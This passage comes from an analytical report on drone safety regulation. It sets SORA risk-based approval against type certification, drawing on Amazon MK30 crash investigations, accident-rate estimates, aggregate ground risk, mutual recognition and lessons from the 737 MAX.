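Amazon first sought a type certificate for its earlier MK27-2 delivery drone, and the FAA (2022) published airworthiness criteria for it. The newer MK30 flies under a section 44807 exemption and an air carrier certificate. FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reported that, to get approval for BVLOS flights, Amazon gave the FAA test data and information on design, operation and maintenance, and demonstrated flights to inspectors.

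On 16 December 2024 two MK30s on Amazon's test range in Oregon shut down their propellers in the air, four minutes apart, and fell from about 217 and 183 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the loss of power to a wrong altitude reading caused by a recent software update. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the finding for one of the crashes.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg article, reports that the update had made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, more prone to errors in rain, and the drones wrongly registered a landing. The MK27 also had two switches that closed on contact with the ground, and its software needed two of the three sensors to agree. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The company called the report misleading and said it had found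 other ways to replicate the removed sensors.

Rain's role is uncertain, because the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The software's role is clearer, since both drones were testing the update and failed within minutes of each other.

The crashes happened during tests of the update, which is when a manufacturer should find such faults. Amazon kept delivering to customers until 17 January 2025, then paused to change the software. It told GeekWire that the crashes were not the main reason for the pause and that service would resume once the updates were "completed and approved by the FAA". Amazon later said that dust near Phoenix could also disturb the altitude readings. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March, about eight weeks after the pause began. The FAA can therefore review an exemption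 holder's software changes much as it reviews a certificate holder's.

Testing caused another accident in February 2025. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon staff were testing the MK30 drone's emergency landing function. They had put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flown a second drone above the MK30. The NTSB classed the accident as a collision.

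The most serious known failure in commercial service occurred in Tolleson, Arizona, at 9:49 a.m. on 1 October 2025, when an Amazon MK30 drone hit a construction crane and its battery caught fire. The drone was flying at about 200 feet, and the crane's tip was about 197 feet above the ground. Amazon's ground crew checked for obstacles from a rooftop twice a day. That morning they finished at about 6:58, and a construction crew raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), which reproduces the factual report, includes no probable cause or recommendation.

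A second MK30 hit the same crane about nine minutes later, according to NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that Amazon paused its service in the area but announced the next day that it would resume on 3 October, while the federal investigations were still open. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle pointed to a systemic problem.

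The area had changed since the last check, and the first impact did not stop the second flight. Better engines or radios would not have prevented these collisions. The pipeline operator could face the same problem if a contractor put up a drilling rig on a farm. The operator would need to check the route shortly before each flight or have landholders report tall equipment, and it would need a rule for grounding the other drones after an unexplained loss.

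### Accident rates and SORA's assumptions

SORA assumes loss-of-control rates that range from once in 100 flight hours at SAIL II to once in 10,000 at SAIL IV. Public data cannot confirm these rates, but it allows some rough comparisons.

The broadest figures come from the UK. CAA research found that 26% of drone owners had lost a drone. Technical failures caused just over half of the losses and pilot error a quarter. The AAIB applied the technical share to the country's 106,000 registered operators and estimated that at least 13,800 drones had crashed or come down out of control. SORA counts pilot error too, which would bring the total to about 21,000. Nobody recorded the hours flown, so the rate depends on how much each operator is assumed to have flown:

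| Hours flown per operator | Implied rate of loss | Compared with SORA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 50 hours | Worse than SAIL II |
| 30 | 1 in 150 hours | Between SAIL II and III |
| 100 | 1 in 500 hours | Between SAIL II and III |

The true rate is probably higher, because the survey leaves out crashes where the owner recovered the drone, and some owners have lost several. But most of these people had no SORA approval and flew consumer drones. The figures suggest that SAIL II's assumed rate is plausible for ordinary drones, but they provide little evidence on whether meeting the objectives at SAIL III or IV brings the improvement assumed in SORA.

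Delivery companies could provide better evidence. By late November 2025, Amazon's MK30 had been in three reported collisions in commercial service, two with the crane and one with an internet cable in Waco, Texas. If all three count as losses of control under SORA, Amazon would have needed to fly about 3,000 hours to match the SAIL III rate, or 30,000 to match SAIL IV. At 15 minutes a flight, that is 12,000 or 120,000 deliveries. FLYING reported that Amazon had not updated its delivery count since passing 100 in 2023. Even if Amazon published its flight hours, three collisions would give only a rough estimate of the rate, because chance could produce three when the average over that many hours was anywhere from about one to nine.

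Zipline and Wing had together completed more than two million deliveries. At ten minutes each, those flights would total about 330,000 hours. If none had ended in a loss of control, that would be enough to support SAIL V's rate of one loss of control per 100,000 flight hours. Outsiders would need both companies' full records of crashes, emergency landings and parachute deployments to check this.

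Those records may become harder to get, because Zipline has asked the FAA to exempt it from sending the agency service difficulty reports, which describe defects and failures (PolicyRisk, *Drones Dodge Rules*, 2025). The FAA took comments on the request until 30 December 2025.

Other events are missing from accident databases or are recorded in a misleading way. The NTSB decided not to investigate the Waco collision, although Amazon had reported it and the FAA looked into it. Alauda did not report its hard landing on 3 July 2019. It took 48 days to report the next day's accident, and it wrote that the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch, which contradicted the pilot's account.

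Losses at drone shows are hard to count for a different reason. A ten-minute show with 500 drones is about 83 flight hours. At the loss rate assumed for SAIL II, an operator would expect 427 losses over about 500 such shows. At Docklands, one decision about the wind caused that many in a single evening. Counting them as one event would hide the number of aircraft that fell, while counting them as 427 events would treat failures with a shared cause as independent.

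These gaps are large compared with the differences SORA is meant to measure. If operators report only one loss in ten, the true rate is ten times the recorded one, a difference of one whole SAIL. A tenfold error in the estimated flight hours has the same effect. CASA could begin to fill the gap with data from the operators in its self-authorisation trial, who must already keep their flight data and report any flight that leaves its planned area. To calculate a rate, it would also need their total flight hours and a record of every crash inside the planned area.

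## Gaps between risk-based approval and type certification

Some differences from type certification would remain even if every drone operator met SORA's safety target and reported every loss, because they involve many operators, several countries or kinds of harm that no single application covers.

### Total deaths across all drones

SORA's target of one death on the ground per million flight hours places no limit on the number of hours. Expected deaths rise in step with flying:

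| Flight hours a year | Expected deaths at SORA's target | Expected deaths at commercial aviation's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 100 | 7.6 |

The last column uses a rate of about one death on the ground per 13 million flight hours, from Blom and Jiang (2021), *Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services*.

No regulator has to approve the combined risk from all flights over an area. A tenth operator over the same suburb must meet the same hourly risk limit as the first. *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) reviewed the methods of EASA, JARUS and the FAA and found that none added up the risk from many flights over one area. The FAA's policy for uncontrolled airspace came closest, because it rated each hazard by how often it would occur in a year, but only for one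 operation at a time. The review covered an earlier version of SORA, but version 2.5 still uses an hourly target.

Type certification doesn't cap total risk either. Its limits for airliners are also set per flight hour, so twice as much flying would mean twice as many expected accidents. Some countries limit the accumulated risk through planning rules. The Dutch rules use "individual risk", the yearly chance that an accident would kill an unprotected person who always stayed in one place. The limit in populated areas near airports and hazardous plants is one in a million. Around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the authorities banned new housing where the risk was above that limit and demolished homes where it exceeded one in 100,000.

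Blom and Jiang applied the Dutch limit to a parcel service whose drones fly up to 3.1 km from a depot. They assumed that each drone was as safe per hour for people below as a commercial aircraft. The risk is highest at the depot because every flight starts and ends there. Even with a 100 m zone of restricted land use around the depot, the service could make only about 0.8 deliveries per resident per year without exceeding the limit, compared with a forecast of 13.1 for Paris. If the drones met only SORA's looser safety target, the service could make less than one delivery per resident every 15 years.

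On their map, 19.5% of residents are above the Dutch limit at ten deliveries a year. Their formula gives about 14%, which is still a large share.

The same problem can arise in the countryside. At SORA's target, 500 hours of pipeline flights a year would cause an expected 0.0005 deaths a year, or one death every 2,000 years on average. If the only people at risk were 50 residents along a short route, each would have an average risk of one in 100,000 a year, ten times the Dutch limit.

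Drone operators can reply that their aircraft may be much safer than the target. Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch RPAS association finds flyaway risk is significantly less than previously accepted* reports an industry estimate of one flyaway per million flight hours, compared with JARUS's estimate of one per 10,000. The manufacturer DJI supplied supporting data, including results from 5.4 million flights with one of its docking stations. The association and DJI both have an interest in lighter rules. A flyaway is also only one kind of loss of control, so the estimate does not cover a drone that crashes onto a house inside its planned area.

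A national quota would also be hard to defend, because it would favour the companies that applied first and could block flights that replace more dangerous van or helicopter trips. A yearly limit on individual risk near depots and busy routes would avoid most of these problems. Regulators could add one without abandoning SORA, because JARUS allows them to adapt the method or impose further requirements. The fleet limits in the proposed American Part 108 would not cap this risk, since they restrict each permit holder but not the number of permit holders.

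Heavy traffic could also raise the risk per hour, because doubling the number of drones in the same airspace roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. JARUS has left collisions between drones to a future version of SORA.

### One in a million and one in a billion

SORA allows one death per million hours, while an airliner may have a given catastrophic failure only once in a billion hours. The first figure counts deaths and the second counts occurrences of one type of failure, so the difference between them does not mean that the drone standard is a thousand times weaker.

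| | SORA's target | The airliner limit |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | Death of an uninvolved person on the ground | One catastrophic failure condition |
| Causes included | All, including pilot error | Failures of aircraft systems |
| Applies to | The whole operation | Each of about 100 assumed failure conditions |
| People mainly protected | Those below | Those on board |

The airliner limit has to be converted into deaths before it can be compared with SORA's target. Regulators derived the limit from a rate of one serious accident per million flight hours. If each accident killed 100 people, there would be 100 deaths per million flight hours, a hundred times SORA's target. Nearly all of those killed would be on board, and airlines' actual death rate is now much lower.

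The result reverses if only people on the ground count. JARUS and EASA (2025) intend SORA's target to keep the risk to people on the ground no greater than that from crewed aviation, but the target is about 13 times looser than the commercial rate that Blom and Jiang used.

The target comes closer to that aim when the comparison is with light aeroplanes. For these, the FAA starts from a rate of one fatal accident in 10,000 flight hours. EASA has cited a ratio of one death on the ground for every 100 fatal accidents, which would give about one such death per million hours. But a city resident who hears that drones will be "as safe as crewed aviation" may reasonably think of airliners.

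"Catastrophic" also means something different for drones. Jiang and colleagues note that JARUS's criteria for certified drones class a failure that could kill one person as catastrophic. On a large conventional aircraft, a failure that kills one occupant can be classed as hazardous, which is less severe. JARUS's limit on catastrophic failures ranges from one per million flight hours for simple light drones to one per billion for the largest, so certification would not necessarily hold the pipeline drone to the airliner figure.

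A fair comparison would count deaths from all causes, on board and on the ground, for the same amount of work. Suppose the pipeline drone replaces a light aeroplane with two people on board. At the FAA's starting rate, a million hours of crewed inspection would involve 100 fatal accidents and up to 200 deaths on board, plus about one on the ground. Over the same hours, a drone that met SORA's target would cause one death. Even if the aeroplane were ten times safer than the FAA's rate implies, the drone would prevent about 20 deaths.

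Most parcel drones replace vans, so they should instead be compared with vans on deaths per parcel, including road deaths. In both cases, the drone figure should come from measured accident rates, because SORA's target is only the level of safety an operation is supposed to achieve. Public records are too incomplete to show whether operations meet it.

### Approvals that do not travel

A type certificate can serve any number of operators in many countries, while a SORA approval covers one operator's use of the aircraft, so a second operator with the same drone has to apply separately. JARUS recommends that authorities consider a "generic location authorisation" for applicants who can draw flight areas and buffers correctly, so that they need not apply again for every site.

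The second application may repeat much of the work in the first. EASA estimates that reviewing a typical SAIL IV design takes up to 180 hours a year, so ten authorities that each reviewed the same drone would spend up to 1,800 hours a year. Researchers at the University of Southampton describe case-by-case authorisation as resource-intensive and hard to scale, but generally effective at finding safety problems.

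Some of the repetition is necessary, because an assessment for Queensland does not show whether a route in France crosses a school. Only the evidence about the drone itself can easily be reused in another country. Europe's design verification reports and Britain's SAIL mark certificates already separate that evidence from the assessment of the operation, but Australia has no equivalent yet.

ICAO describes SORA as a "global, standardized harmonized" method, but JARUS allows each authority to adapt it. The pipeline drone shows how far the results can diverge:

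| Question | JARUS | CASA |
|---|---|---|
| Does a bare declaration that nine in ten residents are away lower the ground risk class? | No | Yes, by one |
| Resulting SAIL over small farms | IV | III |
| Robustness for adverse conditions at SAIL IV | High | Medium |
| Distance considered for containment | 5.4 km | The drone's full range, 50 km in the earlier example |

A manufacturer that prepared its evidence for the Australian SAIL III approval would need more evidence for approval in Europe. An operator with a European approval might face stronger containment requirements in Australia because of a city 20 km from the launch site.

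CASA's principle is to accept international standards, where appropriate, rather than write unique Australian ones. Some of its changes have good local reasons, such as the extra population band for a mostly empty continent. Giving credit for an unsupported declaration has no such reason, and it makes Australian approvals harder for other countries to trust.

Authorities that share a text can still apply it differently. In its 2023 slides *Specific operation risk assessment*, EASA said that harmonisation among EU states "needs to be improved" when operators claim a lower risk of meeting other aircraft. It also acknowledged that SORA 2.0's verbal descriptions of population density had not produced a consistent approach.

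According to Badgi, the proposed Part 108 would require a bilateral agreement between the United States and the country where a drone was made, in addition to evidence that the drone is safe. Critics call this a backdoor ban on Chinese drones, but it would also affect an Australian manufacturer if no agreement between the US and Australian governments covered its product.

Australia's military had to adapt to the US Navy's risk judgements for the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone. The Navy approved the aircraft by relaxing parts of airworthiness codes according to risk. Vicino, an engineer who worked on the programme, explains in *On the Quest to be Reasonably Informed* that those decisions did not fit Australia's risk management rules. Without a certified design to start from, Defence built a separate approval framework for a fleet that will have only four aircraft. Vicino considers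 the framework too labour-intensive to repeat.

*UAS Aviation Safety Rigour* (Zvidza, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers using the framework wrote a list of good design practices, similar to a certification basis, and assessed every shortfall as a possible hazard. Defence had approved an earlier drone, the Shadow-200, by calculating whether it met a numerical safety target. The paper argues for a common approach. Military drones operate under different law from the pipeline drone, but a civil regulator would have to do much the same work if it inherited a design whose requirements another authority had relaxed for operations elsewhere.

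### Harm that SORA leaves out

JARUS leaves infrastructure damage, environmental damage, privacy and financial loss out of SORA. It counts only deaths, partly because authorities hear about almost every one. Regulators may consider the other harms separately.

For the pipeline drone, one of SORA's most serious omissions is fire. The ground risk formula counts only the people the aircraft might strike. If the drone crashed into dry grass in January and started a bushfire that killed someone 5 km away, the formula would not count that death. The operator could reduce this danger by not flying on total fire ban days, but the ground risk class gives it no incentive to do so.

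The pipeline's owner hired the operator and can demand protection for its valves and pumps, but the owner of a power line along the route has no contract with the operator. JARUS's advice to assess infrastructure with its owner is therefore most useful if the operator also contacts the owners of other installations under the flight path.

Type certification covers some of these harms. A design must meet the applicable noise and exhaust emission standards, and the airworthiness codes include fire protection requirements. But the regulator does not examine which sites, such as refineries or nature reserves, an aircraft will fly over or how often, so a helicopter that meets its noise standard can still disturb a town 50 times a day.

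SORA and type certification differ mainly on noise, emissions and fire protection. Neither protects a particular substation or wetland, so other approvals have to cover such sites. The FAA reviews environmental effects separately from safety, as its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* explains, and Australia's infrastructure department regulates drone noise.

### Independent checking and the 737 MAX

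In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had approved the design through traditional certification. In both accidents, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a single sensor failure to cause it. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, but not all the FAA staff responsible for reviewing the system understood the change.

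The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA had convened, concluded that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

The pipeline drone's assessment could depend on a similar assumption, because wrong airspeed data is a major failure condition, rather than a more severe one, only if the autopilot detects the error. At SAIL III, the applicant makes that judgement, and CASA may never see the analysis.

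The 737 MAX crashes show that a regulator's formal finding is not always independent. The FAA had the legal power to question Boeing's assumption but did not have enough information or staff attention to do so. When an applicant submits a declaration under SORA, the regulator does not have to make a finding at all. The crashes are therefore a reason to strengthen checking in both systems, not to treat an applicant's signature as equal to certification.

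The accidents also exposed a weakness in mutual recognition. Many countries had relied on the FAA's approval, so the same mistake affected airlines around the world. But regulators could identify every aircraft of the type, ground all 387 within days and require the same fix for each. SORA has no equivalent way to reach every drone with a shared fault.

Risk-based approval under SORA strains a regulator's capacity by requiring staff to judge many simpler aircraft and local operations, whereas certifying an airliner requires a few specialists to understand an extremely complex design. One likely failure is a shallow review, as when the British regulator accepted the Airspeeder's safety case. Badgi warns that routine flights under the proposed Part 108 could outgrow the FAA's capacity to inspect them, and that the proposal offers little guidance on maintenance standards comparable to those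 for conventional repair shops.

A regulator can discourage false declarations without examining every one in depth. If one in 20 were false, a thorough audit of 20 chosen at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false declaration. The audits would need engineers who could recognise a bad assumption as well as a missing document.

Outside assessors could do some of this work, since EASA allows an authority to designate another organisation to verify evidence at the high assurance level. This adds staff, but the assessor's independence depends on who selects and pays it. Boeing's authorised employees had technical expertise and legal duties to the FAA, but they worked for the company whose aircraft they were checking.

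### When certification is worth its cost

CASA argues that type certification is disproportionate for drones above 150 kg. The argument is stronger for smaller drones, which usually cost less and can strike fewer people. A rough calculation shows why fleet size also matters.

Suppose certifying the pipeline drone would cost $5 million more than a SORA approval. Each drone flies 500 hours a year for ten years and, without certification, would cause deaths at SORA's target rate. Suppose also that certification would prevent all of these deaths, an assumption that favours certification.

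| Drones in service | Total flight hours | Expected deaths without certification | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.05 | $100 million |
| 200 | 1 million | 1 | $5 million |
| 5,000 | 25 million | 25 | $200,000 |

The Australian government values a statistical life at a little over $5 million when it assesses regulations. On these assumptions, certification would be a poor use of money for ten drones, roughly break even for 200 and be clearly worthwhile for 5,000. If certification prevented only half the deaths, the break-even fleet would double. The total cost of repeated SORA applications would also rise as more operators bought the drone, which would make certification worthwhile for a smaller fleet.

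None of the Australian or European thresholds depends on how many drones of a design are in service. A design could therefore grow from a few low-risk approvals to thousands of aircraft without the regulator having to examine it more thoroughly. CASA could track the total hours flown by each model and require a more thorough examination once they reach a set number.

Supporters of recognised design standards object more to the lack of a common starting point than to risk assessment itself. The 2012 sUAS News opinion article *CASA's lead in unmanned aviation* accepted risk-based rules for low-risk areas but called for certification based on sound design and manufacturing for high-risk flights. Even a careful route assessment cannot reveal a badly made part, and the article attributed about a third of losses among one kind of military drone to faulty materials or components, despite hundreds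 of thousands of flight hours. It gave no source for that figure, and drones have changed since.

Vicino proposes a middle course in which regulators assess a design organisation's processes and its engineers' qualifications and experience. If they recognise the organisation as competent, they would then rely on its decisions about which requirements to relax. This would suit manufacturers that update their drones every few months, because the regulator would not have to review each version from the beginning.

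Boeing was among the world's most experienced design organisations, however, and the MCAS assumption still got through its processes. A recognised drone company would also need outsiders to challenge its judgements, particularly when it classes a dangerous failure as less than catastrophic. Published design standards would make this easier, because an assessor could see which requirements the company had relaxed and ask why.
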